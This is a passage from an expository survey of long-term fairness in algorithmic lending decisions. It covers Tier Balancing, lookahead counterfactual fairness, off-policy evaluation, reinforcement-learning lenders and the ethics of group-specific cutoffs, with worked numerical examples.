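0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78

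and the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.50. The decision and the repayment push in the same direction, so the person who was better off gains twice.

The second theorem generalizes the example by showing that, under its assumptions, a perfect predictor always widens the average gap. A perfect predictor also satisfies equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues saw as an advantage of that criterion. Decisions can therefore be perfectly accurate and meet a well-known fairness criterion, yet make the underlying inequality worse.

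However, the proof adds up the changes only for people whose repayment would differ between the groups. If our applicant would default in either group, the bank would refuse them in both, and the tiers would become 0.28 and 0.42, with a smaller gap than before.

Counting everyone gives a less sweeping result. If s is the sum of the two weights, a perfect predictor changes a tier of h to h(1 − s + 2sh) on average, as long as the cap does not apply. The gap between two tiers then grows if they add up to more than 0.5 and shrinks if they add up to less. With s = 0.3, for example, tiers of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.376 and 0.636 on average, which widens the gap, while tiers of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.076 and 0.164, which narrows it. The second pair falls outside the theorem, which assumes that tiers are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. So perfect prediction widens gaps among people who mostly repay,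 but in a very poor population it can narrow them by refusing nearly everyone.

### A counterfactually fair predictor

A counterfactually fair bank makes the same decision about an applicant whichever group they belong to. With a decision weight of 0.2 and a repayment weight of zero, there are two possibilities for our applicant:

| Decision | Tier in group 1 | Tier in group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
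| Before | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Approve in both | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Refuse in both | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The third theorem gives conditions under which such a bank narrows the average gap. It sets the repayment weight to zero and again counts only people whose repayment would differ between the groups. If the bank refuses a share R of the population who are in this position and approves a share S, the average gap changes by

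−(α_D / 3) × R + α_D / (3(1 + α_D)³) × S

The first term, which comes from the refusals, is negative, and the second, which comes from the approvals, is positive. The gap is sure to narrow if S/R is below (1 + α_D)³. For a decision weight of 0.2, this bound is about 1.73, which means the bank can approve up to 63 percent of these people and the gap will still narrow. That figure rises to 77 percent as the decision weight approaches its upper limit of 1/2.

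To get this result, Tang and colleagues make the odd assumption that tiers are spread just as evenly among the people the bank approves as among those it refuses. A bank that can tell good risks from bad ones would approve people with higher tiers, so the 63 percent limit is no guide for a real lender.

### Narrowing the gap by making everyone poorer

The formula counts refusals in the bank's favor, although every refusal in this model makes someone poorer. Without a cap on tiers, shared decisions of this kind would raise both the gap and the average tier if the bank approved more than half the people, and lower both if it approved fewer than half. The cap makes it possible to narrow the gap without lowering the average. With evenly spread tiers and a decision weight of 0.2, a bank can do this by approving between about 55 and 63 percent of people.

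Judging one round at a time makes the problem worse. Suppose one bank approves our applicant in every round and another refuses them in every round, whatever their group:

| Rounds | Always approve: tiers | Gap | Always refuse: tiers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.48 and 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 and 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.69 and 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.20 and 0.31 | 0.10 |
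| 6 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 and 0.16 | 0.05 |

For the first three rounds, the bank that refuses scores better on the measure. By the sixth round, the other bank has raised both tiers to the maximum and closed the gap, while the bank that refuses has left the applicant in each group close to destitute. Philosophers call it "levelling down" when equality increases only because some people lose and nobody gains. Tier Balancing has this weakness as a goal, since two groups with equally low tiers satisfy it.

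The measure therefore needs a condition on levels. A natural condition is that a narrower gap counts as progress only if neither group's average tier has fallen. Requiring that no individual's tier falls would be too strict. When the decision weight exceeds the repayment weight, every refusal lowers the applicant's tier, so the bank would have to approve everyone.

Approving everybody is an easy way to reach the goal in this model. If no tier starts below 0.4 and the weights are 0.2 and 0.1, every tier grows by at least 10 percent a round and reaches 1 within ten rounds. The model omits the bank's losses, puts no limit on the bank's funds, and assumes that defaulters benefit from their loans. All three would have to change to make the model realistic enough for choosing a lending rule.

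### Twenty rounds

Tang and colleagues also simulated 20 rounds of decisions. In the first set of runs, they drew the starting tiers from either truncated bell curves or uniform distributions and used a perfect predictor. The gap between the groups grew in both cases.

They then took the TransUnion credit scores that Liu and colleagues had used and treated each group's scores as its starting tiers. This time the bank used the Level 1 method of Kusner and colleagues, which predicts only from features that the protected attribute does not affect, and it retrained the predictor after every round. The gap narrowed until about round 12 and then began to widen. When the bank simply maximized accuracy, the gap did not clearly narrow.

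In a study that stopped after ten rounds, counterfactual fairness would have appeared to be working. The third theorem suggests one way the later reversal could happen. Whether the gap narrows depends on the mix of approvals and refusals, which changes as the tiers do, so a condition that holds in one round may fail in a later one. We also can't conclude that the gap would have kept growing after round 20. The real data supply only the starting point, and the update rule and chosen weights determine everything after that.

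Kusner and colleagues want predictions to satisfy counterfactual fairness because a person's group should not be a cause of how a model treats them. In the simulation, it is instead one of several candidate rules, and whether it is a good one depends on its effect on later tiers. After round 12, a bank that accepts counterfactual fairness as a duty would keep it, while a bank that wants balanced tiers would start looking for another rule. Both could run the same software for the first 12 rounds, so a predictor built to work against the data generating process can be useful to someone working with it.

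### What the model takes for granted

Nobody can observe a tier, so Tang and colleagues propose using repayment records to learn about it. They prove that among approved people with a given tier, the observed repayment rate equals that tier. But one repaid loan does little to distinguish a tier of 0.6 from a tier of 0.4, and the bank has no repayment records for applicants it refused. The credit score experiment avoids the problem by treating the score as the tier. If scores understate the tiers of one group, a bank could balance the scores and still leave the real circumstances unequal. Tang and colleagues cite methods that can recover hidden variables from data under certain assumptions, but do not apply them.

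Some other long-term criteria do not use a hidden variable. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* describes one called equal improvability, which requires that the same share of rejected people in each group be able to earn acceptance by changing their features with limited effort. This is easier to check than a tier, but the analyst has to decide how to measure effort, and people can sometimes raise their scores without becoming better able to repay.

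Tang and colleagues say they took their multiplicative update rule from evolutionary theory. Under this rule, a loan helps people more if they are already well off. If approval instead added 0.1 to every tier and refusal subtracted 0.1, approving our applicant in both groups would give 0.5 and 0.7, and refusing them in both would give 0.3 and 0.5. The gap would stay at 0.20 either way, so the third theorem would not apply. The paper's experiments don't test which rule is closer to the truth.

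Once the first round begins, group membership also has no direct effect on the next tier, which depends only on the present tier, the decision and repayment. The model therefore leaves out the biased employers of the earlier lending example and every other continuing source of discrimination, which is why balanced tiers can stay balanced. If employers lowered the tiers of group 1 a little in each round, the gap would reopen even if the bank treated both groups alike, just as the gaps in housing, schooling and jobs returned when new discrimination continued.

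Finally, the same people must apply repeatedly. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this suits credit better than college admissions, since most people apply to college once. They also acknowledge that it doesn't suit some medical treatments. In policing, they suggest treating neighbourhoods as the applicants and a neighbourhood's safety as its tier. They accept that real circumstances may involve several hidden factors, and describe their single tier as a first step.

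### Equal futures for the same person

Tier Balancing asks whether two groups end up in the same position. Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a particular person would have ended up in the same position had they belonged to the other group. Let Y⁺ be the person's outcome after they have responded to the prediction. The requirement is

P(Y⁺_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y⁺_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

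This is the formula for counterfactual fairness with the future outcome in place of the prediction.

The two requirements conflict. Zuo and colleagues assume that a person's response depends only on their background factors and the prediction. A counterfactually fair predictor gives both versions of a person the same prediction, so both respond the same way. If their outcomes differed before, they still differ afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, both versions improve by 2 points and the original gap remains. Equal treatment preserves the gap here because the changes are additive, whereas in *Tier Balancing* it widens or narrows the gap.

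To close the gap, the predictor has to treat the two versions differently. The paper assumes a linear causal model in which people change themselves in whatever direction raises their prediction fastest. Let Y̌ be the outcome the person would have had in the other group. The proposed predictor is

Ŷ = (T/2)Y̌² + p₂Y̌ + p₃ + h(U)

T decreases as people respond more strongly, and the analyst fits p₂, p₃ and the function h to the data. The squared term makes the prediction rise more steeply with improvement for someone who would have been better off in the other group, which gives that person more reason to improve. Apart from changes that both versions of a person share, each version's outcome rises by exactly the other's present outcome. For example, a person with an outcome of 3 who would have had 5 in the other group moves to 3 + 5 = 8, and their other self moves to 5 + 3 = 8. Halving the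 weight on the squared term only halves the gap, which satisfies a relaxed version of the criterion that requires the gap to shrink but not to close. The gap can also shrink when both outcomes fall, so the relaxed version needs a condition on the level of the outcomes too.

Zuo and colleagues tested the predictor on 1,000 simulated people with ten features each and outcomes between 0 and 3.73:

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Average gap in future outcomes |
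|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.036 | 1.296 |
| Counterfactually fair | 0.520 | 1.296 |
| Lookahead | 0.064 | 0.000 |

The lookahead predictor removes the gap and loses little accuracy, while counterfactual fairness loses a lot of accuracy and leaves the gap unchanged. But the simulated people follow the same equations and response rule used to derive the predictor, so the experiment confirms the algebra but provides little evidence of how real applicants would respond. The method also needs the outcome each person would have had in the other group, which no record can confirm. Zuo and colleagues expect the exact criterion to be hard to meet when the causal relationships are not linear.

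To make an applicant's group irrelevant to how their life turns out, a bank using this predictor would give them a different prediction because of their group, which counterfactual fairness forbids. In the paper's response model, no predictor can satisfy both requirements for a person whose group has already affected them.

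## Estimating the dynamics and choosing a policy

The lookahead predictor closes the gap between a person's two possible futures because its designers chose the rule for how people respond. A real bank doesn't know that rule, so it has to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay and how a loan, a default or a refusal changes the applicant's condition. It then has to search for the decision rule with the best long-run result. Its own records can help, but they are most informative about the people it already lends to.

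### Judging a new rule from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the results of a new decision rule from data collected under an old one. Creager and colleagues apply it to a bank that has always maximized profit and is considering a switch to equality of opportunity. They use the lending model of Liu and colleagues, who assumed the bank knew every repayment probability exactly. Creager and colleagues assume only that the causal graph is right, and have the bank estimate the rest.

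The simplest method fits a regression to past loans and uses it to forecast the profit on each loan the new rule would make. The forecasts are poor at low scores, where the old rule made few loans. A *doubly robust* estimator corrects them. For each past applicant, let m be the regression's forecast of the profit under the new rule and u the profit on record. C is 1 if the old decision was the one the new rule would make, and 0 otherwise. The probability of such a match, given the applicant's score and group, is p. Slightly rearranged, the estimate is the average over all applicants of

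m + (C / p)(u − m)

Suppose the new rule would lend to 100 applicants with low scores, and the old rule lent to ten of them at random. The regression forecasts an average loss of 1.0 per loan, but those ten loans lost only 0.4 on average. The old rule lent to each applicant with probability p = 0.1, so each loan represents ten applicants. The correction lowers the forecast loss by 0.6, which gives an estimated loss of 0.4. The estimator is called doubly robust because it works if either the regression or the probabilities are right.

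On simulated data, the doubly robust estimator had smaller errors than the regression for both groups. Creager and colleagues then used each estimator to choose the two groups' cutoffs, with the objective

profit − λ × |P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)|

The doubly robust estimator led to better cutoffs, but it works only if the old rule was partly random. If the bank never lent to people with low scores, p is zero and there are no such loans to scale up. The bank in the first section lent only to people with jobs, so it can't use this estimator.

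### A cause missing from the graph

The estimator also fails if the graph omits a variable that affected both the old decisions and repayment. In Creager and colleagues' graph, only score and group affect both, so comparing applicants with the same score and group removes the bias.

Suppose loan officers also interviewed applicants with low scores and learned which of them had a relative who would help in an emergency. The 20 percent with such a relative would repay with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.5. The officers approved 80 percent of those with a relative and 5 percent of the others, but recorded only each applicant's score and group.

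Of every 100 applicants with low scores, 20 got loans, and 16 of those had a helpful relative. The records therefore show a repayment rate of 82 percent. If the bank lent to all 100, the rate would be 58 percent. The regression and the weights rely on the recorded features, so they both give an estimate of 82 percent. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this.

This error can reverse the conclusion about who benefits. Under Liu and colleagues' transition rule, a loan changes a score by 225p − 150 points on average, where p is now the chance of repayment. The bank would expect its new loans to raise scores by 34.5 points, but the loans would lower scores by 19.5 points.

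Creager and colleagues also tested how sensitive long-run results are to errors in the model's equations, keeping the arrows of the graph fixed. They replaced each group's repayment probabilities with those of the whole population, then followed an equal-opportunity rule over several rounds. In one version, only the bank's cutoffs were based on the pooled probabilities, while in the other, people's actual repayments followed them too. Profits changed little in either version, but the average score change within each group was more sensitive, especially in the second. A bank that checks its model only against its profits could therefore miss an error that matters to applicants.

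### Simulating another institution's rule

An analyst who knows the transition rule can skip the estimation and simulate any policy, including another institution's. Creager and colleagues imagine a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600, which makes it easier for minority applicants to get loans. In the simulation, the average outcome for those applicants got worse whenever the bank's cutoff for them was below 600, because the bank was then lending to people whose scores had risen but who were no more able to repay. Demographic parity made the bank more sensitive to the bureau's change than equality of opportunity did, because it led to more loans to people with boosted scores.

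Creager and colleagues think a bureau is unlikely to do this, because its business depends on accurate scores. The exercise can still show how a well-meant change by one institution could go wrong when another acts on it.

### Calculus teachers for New York schools

So far, each decision has affected only the person it concerns. Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*, choose how to spend a limited budget when helping one person also affects others. In their introductory example, two neighbours have the same qualifications but differ in race. A housing agency can pay for one of them to move somewhere with better transport, and property prices then fall for the one who stays. Their yearly incomes five years later would be:

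| Who gets the subsidy | First person's income | Second person's income |
|---|---|---|
| First person | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Second person | $60,000 | $50,000 |

The total is $110,000 either way, so an agency that maximizes total income has no reason to prefer one choice over the other. Kusner and colleagues add a limit on how much anyone may gain from their group membership. Let z list who gets help, with zᵢ = 1 if person i does, and let b be the number of people the agency can afford to help. The agency chooses z to maximize

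Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ]

subject to Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ b and, for every person i and every other group a′,

E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] − E[Yᵢ(a′, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] ≤ τ

The model includes spillovers by letting each outcome depend on the whole list z. If we treat the two neighbours as each other's counterfactuals, the first person's advantage is $90,000 in the first row and $10,000 in the second. A limit of τ = $10,000 therefore selects the second row. Kusner and colleagues set the limit at zero and check only the person who gets the subsidy. The formula requires checking both people, and a limit of zero would then rule out the second row too.

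Their main example uses data on 345 New York high schools. The US Department of Education can pay for calculus teachers at 25 of them and wants more students to take college entrance exams. Students can attend classes at nearby schools, so a new teacher at one school also benefits students at others. The model measures how much a school gains from its students' racial makeup by comparing it with versions of itself whose students are all black, all Hispanic or all white.

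Without a limit on racial advantage, 23 of the 25 teachers go to majority-white schools. With a tight limit (τ = 0.034), the teachers go to majority-black and majority-Hispanic schools, and as the limit loosens, majority-white schools get more of them. Finding the best list is hard in principle because there are so many possible lists, but an integer-programming solver found it in under five minutes.

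This approach works with the data generating process. In an earlier version of their paper, *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) write of their income equation, "We cannot change the equation, but we can change its inputs." They also point out that this would fail if a teacher raised exam-taking by the same amount whatever a school's racial make-up. No choice of schools could then reduce the advantage that comes from race, and the department would need a different kind of programme.

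No teachers were actually hired, so the estimated benefit of calculus comes from comparing existing schools, and those with calculus courses may also have had wealthier parents or more ambitious students. School averages also hide differences between groups within a school. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) reworks the example with disaggregated data on 490 schools, and cautions that taking an entrance exam is only a partial measure of access to higher education.

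### Aiming at a fair long-run population

The New York model makes one allocation and stops. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, look for a lending rule that a bank can apply in every round and that leads the population to a chosen fair state. They describe the population as a Markov chain, in which a person's next score depends on the present round and not on earlier ones. For each group, the probability of moving from score x to score k is

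P(x, k) = Σ over d and y of g(k | x, d, y) × π(d | x) × ℓ(y | x)

Here π is the bank's rule, ℓ gives the probability of repayment, and g is the transition rule. All three may differ by group. A distribution of scores μ is *stationary* if another round leaves it unchanged, so that μ = μP. The bank then solves

minimize J(μ, π) over π, subject to C(μ, π) ≥ 0 and convergence conditions

J might be the bank's long-run loss, and C might limit the long-run gap between groups. The convergence conditions require that people can eventually get from any score to any other, and that the population doesn't cycle. If both conditions hold, the population ends up at the same μ wherever it starts.

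In a constructed example, scores are either low or high, and 10 percent of people with high scores drop to low in each round. Someone with a low score moves up if the bank approves them for a loan and they repay it. The probability of repayment is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. If the bank approves half of the low scorers in group 0 and all of them in group 1, 30 percent of low scorers in each group move up each round. The share with high scores settles at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent, in both groups. A group that starts with 20 percent high scorers reaches 42 percent after one round and 71 percent after five.

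This bank has to go on approving the groups at different rates to keep them equal. If low scorers in group 1 repaid with probability 0.2, approving all of them would bring the group to only 67 percent, and the bank could equalize the groups only by lending less to group 0. If it also had to make a profit, there might be no solution. Rateike and colleagues consider this useful because a policymaker would then know to change the target or try something other than lending.

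They tested the method on credit score data grouped into four bands, with an invented transition rule. The chosen policy led to the same final distribution from all ten random starting populations, and it was nearly as profitable as maximizing profit in each round. A bank that retrained its policy every round to satisfy equality of opportunity reached a similar level of fairness, but did so by lending to everyone.

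The choice of objective matters as much as the method. Under one transition rule, a policy that maximized the population's ability to repay had a smaller equal-opportunity gap for about 40 rounds than the policy designed to limit that gap. After that, the repayment policy's gap became much larger.

The convergence guarantee assumes that the transition rule never changes. A recession or a new bankruptcy law would change it, and the bank would have to solve the problem again.

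### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning doesn't require knowing the transition rule in advance. An algorithm makes decisions, observes the results, and adjusts its decision rule to increase the total reward it expects over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. A bank using this method would learn by approving or refusing real people's loan applications. Rateike and colleagues object that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and repeated deployment, and that it has typically succeeded in games and simulators.

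Researchers therefore build simulated populations. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting characteristics based on a standard dataset of US incomes. A repaid loan increases the borrower's wealth, while a default or a refusal leaves it unchanged. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received more approvals, so a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stops applying.

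The lender learns a rule π that maximizes

(1/T) Σₜ (profitₜ + sγCₜ)

where C is a fairness measure, γ is its weight, and s is +1 for measures the lender should increase and −1 for those it should reduce. The weight rises while the lender misses its fairness target and falls once it meets it. Palit and colleagues measured C either by the groups' average wealth or by their approval rates among creditworthy applicants. For each, they tried penalizing the gap between the groups, maximizing the figure for the worse-off group, and maximizing the two groups' sum. The lender trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps each and then operated for another 3,000.

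The table gives averages over ten runs for a learner that takes into account how its rule affects who applies:

| Fairness target | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Approval rates: penalize the gap | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Approval rates: help the worse-off group | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| Approval rates: maximize the sum | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |
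| Wealth: penalize the gap | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Wealth: help the worse-off group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Wealth: maximize the sum | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

When the lender penalized a gap in approval rates, it soon equalized the rates, and the weight on fairness fell to its minimum. From then on, the lender behaved almost like one with no fairness target. Men started wealthier and applied more often, and eventually received four times as many loans per person as women. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5 to 7 percent, then fell to 1.8 percent.

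Under the three approval-rate targets, 15 to 26 percent of each group never received a loan. Under the wealth targets, nearly everyone received one, except for 6 percent of men when the lender maximized the sum. Only the penalty on the wealth gap made the groups equal, and it cost the lender about a third of the maximum profit. Under the other two wealth targets, women gained seven to ten times as much as men.

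The average gap of 208 in the third row understates how unequal the individual runs were. Its standard deviation is 1,329, which ten positive gaps averaging 208 could not produce, so men must have ended up ahead in some runs and women in others. The gap of 47 has a standard deviation of only 82.

Palit and colleagues also ran a learner that ignored how its decisions affected applications. Under most targets it approved nearly everyone and earned about 1.1 million, but it left a wealth gap of over 3,000 because treating all applicants alike did little for a group whose members had less reason to apply.

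The experiment is good evidence that a lender who cares about people's later circumstances should measure them. It's weaker evidence that a lender should try to reach everybody. In Eutopia, borrowers lose nothing by defaulting, so a loan to someone who will probably default can hurt only the lender. If a default reduced wealth, as it reduces credit scores in Liu and colleagues' model, some of the people the approval-rate targets left out might be better off without a loan.

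### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

The learner in Eutopia doesn't find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study how this affects fairness measures. If a bank tests for equality of opportunity using only applicants whose repayment it observed, the approval rates are 100 percent in both groups, because it approved all of those applicants. An algorithm that relies on these rates will detect no disparity to correct.

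The bank could instead predict the missing outcomes. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of each group that it refuses, and let ε₀ and ε₁ be the average amounts by which it overestimates the repayment of the people it refused. The gap in repayment ability that it calculates is then

calculated gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where each gap is group 1's figure minus group 0's. In the first section's example, 76 percent of group 0 and 48 percent of group 1 would repay, a gap of −28 points. The bank refuses 20 percent of group 0 and 60 percent of group 1, and the refused applicants would repay with probability 0.2. If it predicts 0.4 for all of them, the error is the same in both groups, but the calculated gap is −20 points. The bank has refused more people in group 1, so the same error inflates that group's figure by more.

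Valdrighi and colleagues propose a reinforcement learning algorithm with two added penalties. The first applies when the calculated gap exceeds half the permitted amount, which leaves room for prediction errors. The second applies to rules that make accepted and refused applicants too different from each other, because the outcomes of accepted applicants are then a poor guide to those of refused applicants. In practice, the lender accepts some riskier applicants and learns from their outcomes.

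They compared it with other algorithms in a simulated lending market with ten credit levels. A borrower moves up a level by repaying and down a level by defaulting. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money:

| Lender | Gap in approval among people who would repay | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit | 0.38 | 625 |
| Three algorithms with fairness constraints, using only accepted applicants | 0.30 to 0.41 | 627 to 630 |
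| Fairness constraint, knowing everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 157 |
| New algorithm | 0.05 or less | 246 |

The three fairness algorithms did little or nothing to reduce the gap, as expected. The new algorithm did as well as a lender with perfect information about past applicants, but it gave up about 60 percent of the maximum profit. In a simulation based on a Brazilian school exam, where the aim was to equalize the groups' chances of passing, no algorithm got the gap below the target of 0.05. The gap was 0.12 with the new algorithm and 0.15 with one that ignored fairness.

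The theory requires that anyone the bank might refuse had some chance of approval under its earlier rules, but real lenders often refuse some applicants outright. In one variant, the lender always refused applicants whose calculated chance of approval was below 25 percent, and the gap still stayed around 0.05. Training is a harder problem because it took 500,000 simulated steps. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning on real people may be infeasible when the stakes are high, and they want to adapt the method to historical records. The bank would then face the problems of off-policy evaluation again.

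### Law students who respond to a prediction

Lookahead counterfactual fairness joins the two approaches, because it keeps the comparison used to work against the process but applies it to people's later outcomes. Zuo and colleagues train such a predictor in four steps:

1. Estimate the structural equations from the data.
2. For each person, draw several sets of background factors that fit their record, and from each set calculate the outcome they would have had in the other group.
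3. Calculate the weight on the squared term of the predictor from the equations and the assumed strength of people's responses.
4. Choose the remaining parameters to minimize the prediction error.

They tried this on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used, with sex as the protected attribute. They assumed that students respond to a prediction by changing their knowledge.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Average gap in future grades |
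|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.393 | 0.026 |
| Counterfactually fair | 0.496 | 0.026 |
| Lookahead, half strength | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| Lookahead, full strength | 0.529 | 0.000 |

Halving the future gap adds no error beyond what counterfactual fairness already adds. But the original gap was tiny on a grade scale that runs from −4 to 4, and removing the gap completely raised the error by about a third compared with the unconstrained predictor. The future grades are also calculated from the assumed response, and no student in the data saw a prediction.

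Zuo and colleagues give a version that covers only chosen causal paths. For example, a university that objects to the effect of coaching but accepts the effect of schooling could try to remove only coaching's influence on later results.

### Real records, assumed responses

Most of these experiments start with real data, but researchers supply the part that matters most for working with the process:

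| Study | Real data | What the researchers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Creager and colleagues | Credit scores and repayment rates | How loans change scores |
| Kusner and colleagues | 345 schools | That differences between schools reveal the effect of calculus |
| Rateike and colleagues | Credit scores and repayment rates | How decisions change scores |
| Palit and colleagues | Incomes and demographics | How loans change wealth, and who applies |
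| Valdrighi and colleagues | Credit, reoffending and exam records | How decisions change people's features |
| Zuo and colleagues | Law students' grades | How students respond to predictions |

Palit and colleagues explain that credit datasets are usually snapshots taken under one lending rule, with no record of how the same people fared under another. They add that collecting better data could mean deploying rules that the researcher expects to harm people, which would be unethical and might break fair-lending law. Rateike and colleagues likewise found few datasets that follow people over time, and warn that experts who supply the missing dynamics may confirm what they already believe.

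Zezulka and Genin's 2024 study of public employment services, mentioned in the first section, comes closest to evidence from a real programme. They used Swiss administrative records on real job programmes and their participants to simulate a policy that offers programmes to people at high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. Requiring the risk scores to satisfy demographic parity or equality of opportunity made the simulated policy less effective at reducing both long-term unemployment and the gender gap in it. None of the studies in this section put a long-term fair policy into practice and followed the people it affected.

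### Which assumptions are heavier?

Counterfactual fairness depends on what each person would have been like in another group, which no experiment can check. But a bank that wants to narrow the gap between two groups' average scores needs only the average effect of its loans on people in each group. It could measure this by randomly approving some applicants below its cutoff and following everyone who applied. Kusner and colleagues similarly note that experiments could in principle estimate the objective and constraints of their New York method.

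Working with the data generating process requires fewer untestable assumptions about individuals, but it relies more heavily on assumptions about change over time. Suppose a lending rule narrows a 20-point gap by 5 percent a year, but the bank thinks the rate is 10 percent. After one year, the gap is 19 points instead of the 18 the bank expected, a difference it might not notice. After ten years, the gap is 12 points instead of 7. An experiment on a few hundred applicants could also miss how house prices, rival lenders and the number of applicants respond when the bank changes its rule for a whole city.

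Methods that combine the two approaches, such as the lookahead predictor, depend on both the counterfactual outcomes and the response rule. An error in either can leave a gap in the future even when the calculations show it as closed.

A cautious bank could plan only one or two rounds ahead, lend slightly below its present cutoff, and re-estimate the effects before going further. This would give it evidence about the applicants it knows least about and limit how long a mistaken transition rule could do harm. But the bank would learn very little about effects that take a generation, such as whether a loan to a parent changes which school a child attends.

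## Fair treatment now and equality later

If a bank turns down one applicant to make a loan that helps another borrower's children, the rejected applicant gains nothing from that loan. Research on long-run fairness mostly compares group averages, which hide such trade-offs between individuals. Estimating the transition rule more accurately can't settle whether it is acceptable for a bank to treat someone in a way that would otherwise count as unfair because this leads to a more equal population.

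According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, philosophers use "fairness" both for distributive justice, which concerns who ends up with what, and for the way a particular person is treated.

### The applicant's claim and the unjust distribution

The argument for a constraint starts from what the bank owes each applicant, which is a decision that doesn't count their group against them. A smaller gap in twenty years doesn't compensate someone the bank refused, because other people will benefit from it. On this view, the applicant's claim limits what the bank may do to achieve good results.

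Another reason for a constraint is that nobody can reliably predict the effects of an allocation rule once people respond to it, as the political theorist Jon Elster argues. He concludes that we should judge the procedure, remove known obstacles to good decisions such as prejudice, and "let the chips fall where they may". Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, accept much of this but raise two difficulties. First, a careful procedure can still produce results bad enough to overturn, and nobody can know when to overturn them without looking at outcomes. Second, calling a habit of thought a bias presupposes some idea of a good decision.

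According to the argument from consequences, applying a rule to everyone in the same form does not make it fair if it preserves an unjust distribution. Our first bank asks every applicant whether they have a job, and year after year it refuses qualified people whom biased employers have shut out of work. Someone can object to this without wanting to maximize total welfare, since they may care mainly about equality or the worst off.

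But the qualified applicant without a job also has a claim about how the bank decides their own case. Counterfactual fairness supports this claim, since the applicant would have had a job as a member of group 0. Both arguments can therefore be reasons to reject the bank's rule. They lead to different conclusions when helping this applicant means treating somebody else worse.

### A lower cutoff for one group

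Suppose the bank lends to members of group 0 with at least a 0.8 chance of repaying, and to members of group 1 with at least a 0.7 chance. It refuses an applicant from group 0 with a 0.75 chance and approves an applicant from group 1 with the same chance. Under the transition rule of Liu and colleagues, the extra loans to group 1 raise that group's average score.

The refused applicant has a serious complaint, because they did not cause the gap and may be poorer than the person who got the loan. In their survey, Tang and colleagues distinguish corrective justice, in which a wrongdoer restores what a victim lost, from distributive justice, which concerns how to share goods among many people. The lower cutoff fits corrective justice poorly, because employers did the wrong but the refused applicant bears part of the burden of correcting it.

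A defender could reply that the applicant from group 1 would have had a 0.85 chance without the employers' bias. This reply uses the reasoning behind the constraint, which justifies a lower cutoff only for people whom discrimination has held back. Someone who wants equality would support the same cutoff for a different reason, and only as long as it narrowed the gap, whatever had happened to the individual applicant.

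The bank could also lend to everybody with at least a 0.7 chance of repaying. In the made-up population, nobody in group 0 had a chance between 0.7 and 0.8, so this single cutoff would approve the same people as the two separate cutoffs. In a real town, some people in group 0 would fall in that range, and lending to them would cost the bank money. On a loan to someone with a 0.75 chance, the bank expects to lose a quarter of what it earns on a repaid loan. Anyone who defends separate cutoffs by their consequences has to show that this extra cost is too high.

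Separate cutoffs are easier to defend if they are temporary. Fazelpour and colleagues note that in Hu and Chen's labour market model, equality can outlast a temporary policy that uses group membership. A time limit reduces the number of people the cutoffs disadvantage, but it doesn't help those who apply while the cutoffs are in place.

In the United States, the law largely settles this case. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, while *disparate impact* arises when a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. Separate cutoffs by race are disparate treatment. As Fazelpour and colleagues point out, the doctrine also covers deliberately using proxies. The bank therefore could not get around it by lowering the cutoff in postcodes it picked because group 1 lives there.

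Special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for underserved groups, used to offer a way around this. In June 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on how to run them (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026). In August, seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 statement encouraging the programs (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026). In *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*, Place (2026) describes the agencies' new guidance as forbidding the programs and says some banks had already ended theirs.

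The courts may still change the legal position. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on October 29 over the bureau's removal or narrowing of three fair lending protections. A ruling would determine what lenders may do, but it would not change the strength of the refused applicant's moral complaint.

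### Lending at random to learn who would repay

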